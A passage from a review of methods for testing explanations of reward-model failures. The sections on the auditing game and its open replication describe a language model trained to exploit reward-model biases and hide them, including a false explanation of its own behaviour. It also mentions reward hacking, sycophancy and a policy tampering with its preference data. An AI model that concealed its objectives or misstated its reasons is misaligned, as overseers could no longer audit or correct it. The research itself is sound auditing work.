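On the original comparison, the judges have the same verdict, reason and rationale consistency. But the limit affects judge A's verdict and hardly affects judge B's, which depends on formatting. Once an edit brings the set within the limit, judge B can no longer cite the limit, so it will probably cite another fault and reject the set anyway. The investigator should also rewrite the original without fixing anything, to separate the effect of an edit from the effect of rewriting.

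Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use a related test that changes only the labels on the texts. Language models judge pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older kind of program. The labels saying which is which are absent, correct, swapped, or replaced with an impressive but meaningless badge. Because the texts stay the same, any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the labels. The researchers also look at cases where the verdict stays the same but the explanation shifts to suit the label. They found that both the source labels and the badges had substantial effects. These effects were much smaller when judges first had to write notes with quotations from the source text and could then score the summaries only from those notes.

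This test can expose a false explanation, but passing it shows only that the judge ignores labels. The judge might still choose by length while citing accuracy as its reason. Fixing the fault that a judge names, to see whether its choice changes, is a more direct check. However, it requires a new edit for every reason and works only for faults that someone can fix without changing much else.

Tests inside the network require similar caution. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) distinguishes activations that can change a judge's verdict when researchers alter them from activations the judge actually used to reach it. Similarly, judge B might change its verdict if someone rewrote its critique to praise the first set of advertisements. That would show that the critique can influence the verdict, but not that the character limit influenced it.

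Developers could build the editing test into training by rewarding a stated reason only if fixing the fault it names changes the verdict. RewardExplainer used a similar test to train a separate model that explains rewards, and more than half of that model's explanations still failed.

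## How to test whether an explanation is true

One way to test an explanation is to fix the fault that a judge names and check whether the judge's verdict changes. There are at least four other tests. Different tests establish different things, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What a pass shows | Why a true explanation might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the named cause and see whether the output changes | The edit affected the output | Another cause was enough to produce the same output |
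| Use the explanation to predict preferences between new responses | The explanation describes something that accompanies high rewards | It concerns something rare |
| Plant a cause in a model and see whether a method finds it | The method can find causes of that kind | The planted cause never took effect |
| Repair the model on the basis of the explanation | Something about the repair helped | The repair was too weak, or the failure had a second cause |
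| Give the explanation to people and see whether they do better at a task | People can use it | It is too complicated |

The planted cause tests a method for finding explanations, while the other tests also work for a single explanation.

### Ratings by a judge model

Researchers also ask language models to rate explanations, which takes much less work than testing them. Suppose two reward models both prefer a response that is longer and more confident than its rival, but one rewards only length and the other rewards only confidence. The explanation "it won because it is longer" is then true only of the first model. A judge that sees only the two responses and which one won has no basis for rating the explanation differently in the two cases, because it has the same information in both.

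Such a judge can check whether the responses differ in length, and whether length is something reward models tend to favour. A low rating can therefore expose some false explanations, such as one that credits the winning response with a property it doesn't have. A high rating mainly shows that the explanation is plausible. In *RewardExplainer*, the judge rated the explainer trained by imitation slightly above GPT-4o for the reward model FsfairX (1.33 against 1.29 out of 2), although slightly fewer of its explanations passed the edit test.

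### Editing the named cause

Editing a response is the most direct way to test whether one of its features affects the reward, but almost any edit changes the reward a little. Suppose rewording a response without altering its content typically moves the reward by 0.4 in either direction. If removing the bullet points then lowers the reward by 0.3, that is no evidence that the bullet points mattered. An investigator needs to try several neutral rewordings to learn how large a change must be to count as evidence.

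An explanation can also pass the test when the cause it identifies isn't a fault. On the harmlessness data, Jiang and colleagues' edits reversed 71% of the reward models' correct preferences and 67% of their mistaken ones, so someone still has to judge whether a preference was right.

Overlapping causes are harder to deal with. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to any response that is long or confident, and no extra points for being both:

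| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 3 |
| Long | 3 | 3 |

Changing one attribute at a time can miss what causes a reward. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to a response that is long, confident or both, and rewards nothing else. An investigator shortens a long, confident response, and the reward stays at 3. She restores the length and adds hedges, and the reward is still 3. These tests wrongly suggest that neither attribute matters. Halpern's remedy for backup causes, which is to hold some facts at their actual values, doesn't help here. When she removes the length, the response's actual tone is still confident, which is enough for 3 points. The reward falls to 0 only when she shortens the response and adds hedges at the same time.

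The explanation would also fail if tested in both directions, as in *RewardExplainer*. Lengthening a short, hedged rival response raises its reward by 3, but shortening the winning response doesn't change its reward, so "length" fails the second test.

Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose length adds 3 points to the reward, but only for responses that aren't confident. If 90% of the responses in a dataset are confident, the average effect of length is 0.3 points. A developer might reasonably ignore an effect that small and remove the reward for confidence instead. After that correction, length adds 3 points to every response. The estimate of 0.3 was correct, but only for the reward model before the correction.

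The opposite mistake occurs if a reward model gives 3 points only to responses that are both long and confident. Removing either attribute lowers the reward by 3 points, so the two effects add up to 6 even though the response only earned 3. One way to avoid this is to use the Shapley value, which adds the attributes one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages what each contributes. In this "both" case, length adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 1.5. In the "either" case, where one attribute is enough to earn all 3 points, length adds 3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is also 1.5. The shares now add up to 3, but they are the same for two reward models that need different repairs. Removing one attribute lowers the reward in the "both" case, but not in the "either" case unless the other is removed too.

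Scoring all four versions of the response would distinguish the two cases. That is easy for two attributes, but the 15 attributes that Jiang and colleagues use would require 32,768 versions of every response. Testing only pairs would still mean 105 combinations, so in practice investigators have to guess which causes might overlap.

### Predicting new preferences

If an explanation describes a general tendency, it should help someone predict which of two new responses will get the higher reward. This test doesn't require rewriting responses, so it avoids the side effects of edits. However, an explanation can pass the test by naming a feature that merely correlates with whatever actually affects the reward.

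In the earlier example, a reward model gives 1 to accurate answers and 0 to inaccurate ones, and 80% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones are accurate. Someone who wrongly believes that the model rewards length will predict that a long answer gets a higher reward than a short one. In random pairs of a long and a short answer, the long one gets the higher reward 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7) and the short one 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). The rest are ties. The false explanation is right in 90% of the pairs that aren't ties.

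Any number of new pairs from the same source would give the same result. To expose the mistake, the investigator needs answers whose length and accuracy are unrelated, for which the prediction would be right only half the time. True explanations can also do badly on this test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a real preference for triple spaces, but it would predict almost nothing about ordinary responses, which hardly ever contain them.

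In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) used a prediction test with a neural network in place of a person. They learned a reward function from expert behaviour in a small simulated building on fire, where an agent rescues people and fights the flames. Each explanation of the reward function shows two short trajectories that start from the same situation but continue differently, with the average reward of each. They trained the network on 800 of these explanations and had it predict the rewards of new trajectories.

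The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they accounted for at most 36% of the variation. Networks trained on randomly generated contrasts did much worse, which suggests that choosing good contrasts matters. But each explanation also contains two trajectories with their rewards, and a network can learn from these as it would from any labelled data. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks learned anything from the contrast between the trajectories.

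Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also doesn't show that the explanations would inform people. Keeping the trajectories short made hardly any difference to the network, but it might matter a lot to a person, who can compare only a few things at once.

### Planting a cause

Researchers have no known correct answer against which to check an explanation of a natural failure, so they build in a cause or a correlation themselves and test whether a method handles it correctly. Min and colleagues did this with flipped labels, Nautiyal with a reward for a nonsense word, and Reber and colleagues with misleading correlations between attributes.

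A more ambitious version tested people who were investigating a finished policy. Anthropic ran it in 2025 as an "auditing game", which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku further on invented documents, such as blog posts and paper abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study of reward models. The documents described 52 made-up biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor.

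The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, using demonstrations and a simulated reward model that had those biases. One of the 47 was a penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect the model's behaviour. This penalty, together with training against probing questions, taught the model not to reveal what it was doing.

Such training could have produced 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues wanted a single, more general cause, which was a tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly favour. They checked this in three ways:

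- The model also exploited the other five biases, which had appeared in the documents but not in the later training.
- When a prompt included a news article about a new reward-model bias, such as a fondness for blocks of code, the model sometimes followed it in answers about something else. It did this more often than when the article attributed a bias to, say, mathematicians.
- When they left out the documents and repeated the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behaviour.

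The last check matters most for testing explanations because it shows that the effect would not have occurred without the documents. A team that named them as a cause would therefore be right.

### How the four teams did

The teams didn't know how the researchers had trained the model. They had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other habits with the same root cause. To pass, a team had to attribute the habit to reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases, so a plausible explanation alone was not enough.

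| Team | Access | Main tools | Hours until discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder, prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights (not used) and training data | Prefilled answers, keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and responses only | Conversation with the model | Not found after 14 or more | 70 or more |

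All three successful teams found the invented documents, which were about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data they received. On team 1, a researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features of a sparse autoencoder became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and its examples led directly to the documents. Team 2 first catalogued the model's odd habits and found a similar feature after a longer search.

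Team 3, which had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, wrote the openings of answers and had the model continue them. One opening was written as a private note ending "I should remember not to mention". The continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for. However, the team had just found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that kept recurring in the generated text, a shortcut that would probably not exist in a real audit.

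Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the root cause. One problem was that it couldn't rule out simpler explanations, for example that developers had directly trained each habit. The other teams could check the data and see that demonstrations of some habits were missing.

Access to the data seems to have made the biggest difference, because team 3 also used the model only through prompts and responses. But the teams varied in size and experience, and team 4 came from outside Anthropic, so four results aren't enough to tell how much was due to access and how much to skill. It is also unclear how much the sparse autoencoder helped. In a later analysis, Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning would have led team 1 to the same documents, although the autoencoder worked better for some other prompts.

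The game was easier than most real cases in that the cause was written down in the training data. A team investigating sycophancy that comes from thousands of slightly skewed comparisons would have no such document to find. The game may have been unrealistically hard in another way, because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to hide the answer.

### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, in December 2025 (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same documents but replaced the demonstrations and reinforcement learning with DPO. Their model also exploited biases that the DPO training had left out.

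In the replication, the model gave a plausible but false explanation after secrecy training. Before that training, a user asked why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, and the model correctly attributed this to a bias in reward models. After the training, it answered the same question by saying that the odds format is just a helpful way to express probabilities. Most readers would probably find the second answer more natural, and it can be identified as false only because the true cause was planted.

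Methods that rely on prompts alone worked less well in the replication than in the original study. Marks and colleagues got information about the biases in 1.2% of samples by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a text about "the assistant". In the replication, both figures were close to zero after the secrecy training.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary version of Llama. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, they found one that was active both on the invented documents and where the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding a film recommendation. In ordinary Llama, this feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and only partly to text about machine learning, so an investigator who didn't already know the answer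 might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team. The evidence for its role is also correlational, because it shows where the feature is active, not what happens when someone switches it off.

### Repairing the failure

If an explanation of a failure is true, acting on it should reduce the failure. But many other things also reduce failures, including more training of almost any kind.

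Imagine a reward model that ranks 200 pairs wrongly. An explanation attributes 100 of these mistakes to a preference for jargon and doesn't apply to the other 100. A team fine-tunes three copies of the reward model on equal amounts of data, with these results:

| Fine-tuning data | Jargon mistakes corrected | Other mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that penalise jargon | 60 | 30 |
| Pairs that penalise an unrelated attribute | 32 | 31 |
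| Ordinary preference pairs | 30 | 30 |

Without the last two rows, we would overestimate how strongly correcting 60 of the 100 jargon mistakes supports the explanation, since about half of the improvement would have happened anyway. The other half supports the explanation because it appears only with the jargon pairs and only among the mistakes that the explanation covers. If the jargon pairs had corrected 60 mistakes of each kind, they would have been good training data, but that would not be evidence that jargon caused the mistakes.

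The row for an unrelated attribute works like a placebo. The team would make those pairs the same way, for example by having GPT-4o rewrite the rejected responses. If training on these pairs also corrected 60 jargon mistakes, the benefit would come from something the two sets share, such as learning to reject text that GPT-4o has rewritten.

Liu and colleagues used neither ordinary data nor a placebo as a control. *RewardExplainer* included ordinary data but no placebo. Xiao and Aranguri came closer to having both controls, because they compared equal numbers of pairs chosen by different methods.

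Even a well-controlled repair can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose confidence causes a failure, but a team blames length and trains the reward model to prefer shorter answers. If most of the long answers in the training data are also confident, the training will penalise confidence too, and the failure will become rarer. The team could discover this by testing the reward model on long, hedged answers, where its scoring should improve if length was the cause but not if confidence was.

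A failed repair is also ambiguous. In the example where either length or confidence earns 3 points, a long, confident response keeps all 3 after the reward for length is removed. A team that saw no improvement might conclude that length had nothing to do with the score, when the explanation "It scored well because it was long" was only incomplete. The policy may also keep giving a bad answer after the reward model has stopped scoring it highly, because the starting model was so likely to give that answer.

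### Giving explanations to people

People who receive an explanation of a reward should understand the reward better, but there are several ways to measure understanding. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four measures for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features:

- People describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions.
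- They pick the relevant features from a list and give them weights.
- They choose which of several trajectories the robot would consider best.
- They demonstrate the best trajectory themselves.

Each measure has a maximum score of 1. For the first two, the score is the number of features and rankings that the person's answer shares with the robot's reward, divided by the number that appear in either. If the robot uses distance and time and gives distance more weight, its reward has three items, two features and one ranking. Someone who names these but adds noise as the least important feature has listed six items, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. For the third measure, the score is the share of correct choices. For the demonstration, it is the reward of the person's trajectory divided by the highest possible reward, so a trajectory that earns 8 out of 10 scores 0.8.

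*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four such metrics with people and found that they reflect two underlying components, knowledge of the features and their weights and knowledge of the resulting behaviour. An engineer might therefore be able to list everything a reward model favours and still fail to predict what a policy trained on it will do.

*RewardExplainer* and similar methods aim for short descriptions, which experiments with people support to some extent. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared types of explanation for rewards with different numbers of features. People understood rewards with more features less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information also increased their workload. Abstractions,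 which combine several features into a broader concept, were the next most effective and reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

Some explanations have no measurable effect on their own. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well 124 people understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of what the agent was attending to, one saw bars showing the types of reward it expected, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

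*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is the most relevant study for repair. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. Earlier demonstrations had neglected one feature, such as the distance from a laptop. Each participant gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after receiving an explanation that named the neglected feature. The explanation was always correct.

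Merker and colleagues measured how well trajectories chosen using the learned reward did on the true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range. The score rose by 0.021 after people received an explanation, but fell by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot. However, the learning algorithm gave extra weight to the named feature only in the explanation condition. When the researchers used that weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Without the extra weight, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the learned reward slightly worse (−0.017).

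The explanation did change people's demonstrations. Most people reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features. When people watched the robot instead, they often misidentified what it had neglected. So part of the benefit may come from the algorithm having information about what the person was trying to show. Reported workload hardly differed between conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

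All of these studies concern robots or games. No published controlled study appears to have tested whether explaining a language reward model helps people predict its scores, find its faults or correct them. Such a study would need a group that gets mismatched explanations, such as ones written for other pairs of responses. Comparing only with people who get no explanation wouldn't show that an explanation helped because it was true, since people can do better even with a false one, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading highlights shows.

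## Does explaining a failure lead to a better fix?

An explanation can be true and still be of little use to developers who want better answers from a policy. The argument for explaining failures needs five premises:

1. The failure came from the reward model.
2. The explanation names a real cause.
3. Developers can remove that cause without losing something they want to keep.
4. A policy trained on the corrected reward model gives better answers.
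5. The explanation leads to a better fix than developers would have found without it.

If each of the five premises held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases. A repair can still work when a premise is false, but its success is then poor evidence for the explanation.

### Failures that start outside the reward model

Developers can check the first premise by scoring the bad response and a better one with the reward model. If the bad response scores higher, as responses with invented details did under the Skywork reward model, the reward model is at least part of the problem. If the better response scores higher, the failure may come from the policy itself.

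Changing the reward can help even then. In the earlier example, with β at 0.5, a lead of 1 for the refusal wasn't enough, because the starting model wrote the confident answer fifty times as often as the refusal. A lead of 2 would be enough, because it multiplies the refusal's odds by e⁴, or about 55. But if 73% of people really do choose the refusal, this fix would make the reward model less accurate, because it would now predict 88%.

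Gaps in the preference data are harder to spot. If no pair covers job interviews, the reward model has to extrapolate from pairs about other things, such as casual clothes. A search like that of Liu and colleagues will still return the closest pairs available. Unlearning those pairs would penalise reasonable advice without filling the gap.

A policy can also influence the reward model by shaping the preference data that developers use to train that model, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026).

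### Values inherited from pretraining

Reward models inherit some of their preferences from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. Half of their 54 prompts asked about the best thing and half about the worst.

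The scores were summarised using a list of words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When scoring words as the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

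The language models underneath have the same tendencies. To compare them, Christian and colleagues ran the formula for the best policy backwards, calculating the reward that would turn one language model into another. Apart from a constant, a token's reward is β times the logarithm of this ratio:

probability under the second model / probability under the first model

This ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model is likely to produce, so they multiplied its logarithm by the token's average probability in the two models. A token that rises from 10% to 40% then scores 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. One that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost zero, although its probability has grown a thousandfold.

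Of about 85,000 tokens scored for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model.

The ten reward models could still have differed because of their preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from these two small language models, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. They estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from those based on the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two existing reward models, based on Gemma and Llama, differed strikingly even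 after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training objective included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

When two reward models trained on the same preference pairs disagree, the pairs alone can't explain why. The choice of starting model is a cause by the but-for test, and a developer who looks only at the preference data will miss it. But adding preference data still reduced the gap between the models, so developers don't always have to change the cause of a failure to repair it.

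These experiments mostly concern one-word answers, and people may disagree about whether preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is a fault. It isn't clear to what extent reward models inherit failures such as sycophancy in this way.

### When the preference data hide the cause

The best support for the second premise comes from retraining. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted the pairs they had traced and retrained, harmful responses became much rarer. An explanation that hasn't been tested this way can correctly describe what the reward model does but be wrong about why it does it.

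Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse preference data the way a statistician would analyse a medical study. The prompt and its two responses are the treatment, and the labeler's choice is the outcome. They show that the choices in the data reveal what people would choose in general if three assumptions hold:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those responses.
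- **No confounding:** which texts people see is unrelated to what they would prefer.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

The second assumption fails easily, because many datasets come from people who write their own prompts and then judge the responses. In one example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do.

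Suppose half of all users are experts, and that experts prefer jargon to plain language 80% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. If they all judged the same pairs, jargon would win half the time. But responses with jargon mostly come up in the experts' conversations:

| Users | Comparisons of jargon with plain language | Jargon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90 | 72 |
| Others | 10 | 2 |
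| Total | 100 | 74 |

If the reward model treats all these comparisons alike, it will learn a reward for jargon of ln(74/26), or about 1.05. Rewriting responses would confirm that jargon raises the reward by this much. A search of the training data would find the experts' comparisons, and each label would be sincere and sensible. But if a developer concluded that the reward model is biased towards jargon and removed the reward for it, she would make the model worse for half its users.

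She needs to know that experts wrote most of the prompts that led to jargon, and she can't learn this by editing responses. Because the reward model also reads the prompt, it could partly adapt by rewarding jargon only for specialist questions. But then a patient who asks a specialist question would get an answer written for a doctor. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for who is judging, which requires developers to record who that is. Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, although people would still disagree about jargon.

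The third assumption fails when features nearly always occur together. For example, complete answers are rarely short. If every preferred response is long and complete and every rejected one is short and incomplete, then a reward of 2 for completeness, a reward of 2 for length, and a reward of 1 for each all fit the data equally well. The reward model may learn any of them.

Investigators can write answers with the missing combinations themselves, a kind of targeted intervention that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advocate. For example, investigators can score a short, complete answer with the reward model to see what the model has learned. But to find out what people wanted, they have to show people the new answer and ask.

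### What a repair removes besides the fault

Removing the cause of a failure sometimes does little harm. Movva et al., for example, relabelled votes against refusals without significantly harming other abilities. In other cases, the fault is tied to something developers want. Correcting OffsetBias for length may have led it to penalise complexity, and Fein and colleagues couldn't remove sycophancy along one direction without side effects.

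An attribute can also be a fault in one task and a merit in another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, since a summary should be more concise than creative writing. A length penalty strong enough to cut 50 unnecessary words from a summary may also cut 50 words from a story that was already the right length. The explanation "the reward model favours length" does not by itself give a developer a reason to treat the two tasks differently.

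Such losses are easy to miss. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with harmful requests. The agents trained policies directly rather than correcting a reward model, but measuring side effects poses the same problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested each method for its effect on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and rejected it only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

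With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass this check despite losing about 11 to 13 points. All ten selected methods scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop alone could be noise, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance, even though some of the methods started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

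Losing some ability may be acceptable if it greatly reduces deception. An explanation can help developers decide by suggesting what to measure. For example, if they know that a repair targets length, they can check complexity and confidence before and after the repair.

### From a better reward model to a better policy

Researchers usually judge a corrected reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two existing responses. A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, because accuracy doesn't measure how much higher one response's reward is than the other's. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.5, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds under the best policy by about 1.2, while a lead of 3 multiplies them by about 400. Two reward models that rank every test pair identically can therefore produce very different policies.

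Whether the mistakes share a pattern also matters. Suppose one reward model gets 20 of 100 test pairs wrong, and the mistakes have nothing in common. Another gets only 5 wrong, but each time it prefers a response with invented details. The second model is more accurate, yet a policy trained on it can raise its reward by inventing details in every answer. The first model may have no single flaw that a policy can exploit as widely.

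Several of the studies covered earlier went on to train a policy. The table compares each changed reward model with its unchanged or differently trained counterpart.

| Change to the reward model | Its accuracy | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron edits, FsfairX | 86.7% → 86.8% | Win rate 49.7% → 51.2% |
| Neuron edits, GRM | 89.0% → 89.1% | Win rate 47.5% → 50.1% |
| Bonus for critiques like people's | 61.6% → 63.4% | Judges preferred it in 52% of cases and the other policy in 39% |
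| Reward for reasons like experts' | 84.9% → 87.1% | Creative writing 62.0% → 69.1%, difficult prompts 19.1% → 21.2% |
| *BiasReducer*'s edits, RM-Mistral-7B | Higher on tests of bias | Quality 4.29 → 4.53 for one policy, 4.02 → 4.01 for another |

The policies mostly improved, which supports the fourth premise. Liu and colleagues' policies also improved, but their study lacked the controls needed to show why. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to predict how much a given gain in accuracy will improve a policy. *BiasReducer*'s results suggest there may be no fixed relationship between the two, since the same edited reward model helped one policy and not the other.

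The largest claimed gains come from simulated robots. Hwang and colleagues report that training with reasons improved reward accuracy by a factor of up to 1.5 when conditions changed, and policy performance on new tasks by a factor of up to 2. These figures are best cases. A robot that picks up cubes also has far fewer ways to exploit a reward than a language model that can write any text.

Published successes may also make these methods look more effective than they are, because many of those that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed had no results on a policy's behaviour, and some of the others made something worse.

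Training is expensive, so some researchers instead have a policy write N responses and keep the one with the highest reward. This is a weaker test because it can make a given response at most N times as likely. If N is 32, a flaw that appears in one response in a million will still appear in fewer than one in 30,000. Training has no such limit, so a reward model that looks safe in this test may still have a flaw that a trained policy would exploit.

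### Correcting a reward model without a diagnosis

Even a repair that satisfies the first four premises may not have needed an explanation. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models to ignore irrelevant attributes without finding out which ones they respond to. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model, called the oracle, lists the attributes that ought to decide the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
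2. It rewrites existing answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. Each rewrite forms a new preference pair with the original.
3. Crome takes pairs of answers, both old and new, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the label is a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.
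5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the pairs kept in step 4.

For a tie, the loss is −½ × (ln P + ln(1 − P)), where P is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the rewards of tied answers closer together.

Suppose the oracle makes an answer clearer, and the new version is also longer. On the original question, the clearer answer should score higher. On an unrelated question, the two should tie, but a reward model that rewards length will score the longer one higher. Training on these ties therefore discourages rewarding length without anyone having to identify length as a problem.

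The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the prompt.

| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's advantage over RRM was greatest in safety for two of the three starting models, but RRM did better on difficult chat questions for the two larger ones. When the reward models compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one, Crome was also less affected by 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change to the text, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

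Srivastava and colleagues trained no policy on these rewards in their main experiments, but did use the rewards to choose the best of N responses. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases and worse in 14% when N was 4, and better in 45% and worse in 22% when N was 32. The researchers see the consistent gains as evidence that Crome is robust to rare flaws, which are more likely to turn up among many responses. But Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that had a winner at both values of N, so its lead grew only because ties became less common.

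Crome still depends on an oracle model's opinion of what makes an answer good. The 2026 conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes the attributes as those that the oracle "deems to be" relevant. The choice of oracle also seems to affect Crome's advantage over RRM. In the direct-comparison design, Crome led by 5.3 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle and by 2.6 points with the open model Gemma-3-27B. The paper takes the second result as a sign that the strength lies in the method and not only in the oracle's knowledge. That is reasonable, but the lead was only about half as large with Gemma.

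Step 4 also uses some information about the reward model's faults, since it selects pairs on which an ordinary reward model does badly. These pairs show where the reward model goes wrong, but not why. This may be enough for training, but a developer who wants to predict the next failure would also need to know the reason.

None of these results compares Crome with a repair based on a diagnosis of the same reward model, using the same resources. The closest evidence is *RewardExplainer*'s control, in which an equal amount of ordinary preference data produced more than half of the improvement on one benchmark. The diagnosis apparently accounted for some of the improvement on that benchmark, but less than half.

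### What diagnosis contributed to automated research

Chen and colleagues' agents fixed failures largely by trial and error. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap to a perfect result the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 40% of the other would give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. Closing none of the gap on one benchmark would make the overall score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on the other alone.

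The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, and because the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high.

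Explanations did play a part in this work. Before the trials, other agents surveyed the literature, and one of them covered why each failure arises. The agents also had to write down the motivation for each method before they saw its results, so they couldn't change it to fit the scores. But they ranked the methods by score, and nobody tested whether the reasons were true.

In the deception example that Chen and colleagues publish, the best human proposal and the best agent's method both start from the diagnosis that the model knows the correct answer but abandons it under pressure. They also propose nearly the same remedy, training the model to give the answer it would give without the pressure. The agent's method still closed more of the gap. The diagnosis can't explain the difference, since both had it. Repeated trials and refinements are a more likely reason, although the diagnosis may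 have helped both.

In an experiment on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it, which suggests that the survey helped somewhat. But the experiment compared only one run with another, and the survey contained detailed instructions for existing methods as well as explanations of failures. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers would have to give some agents only the instructions.

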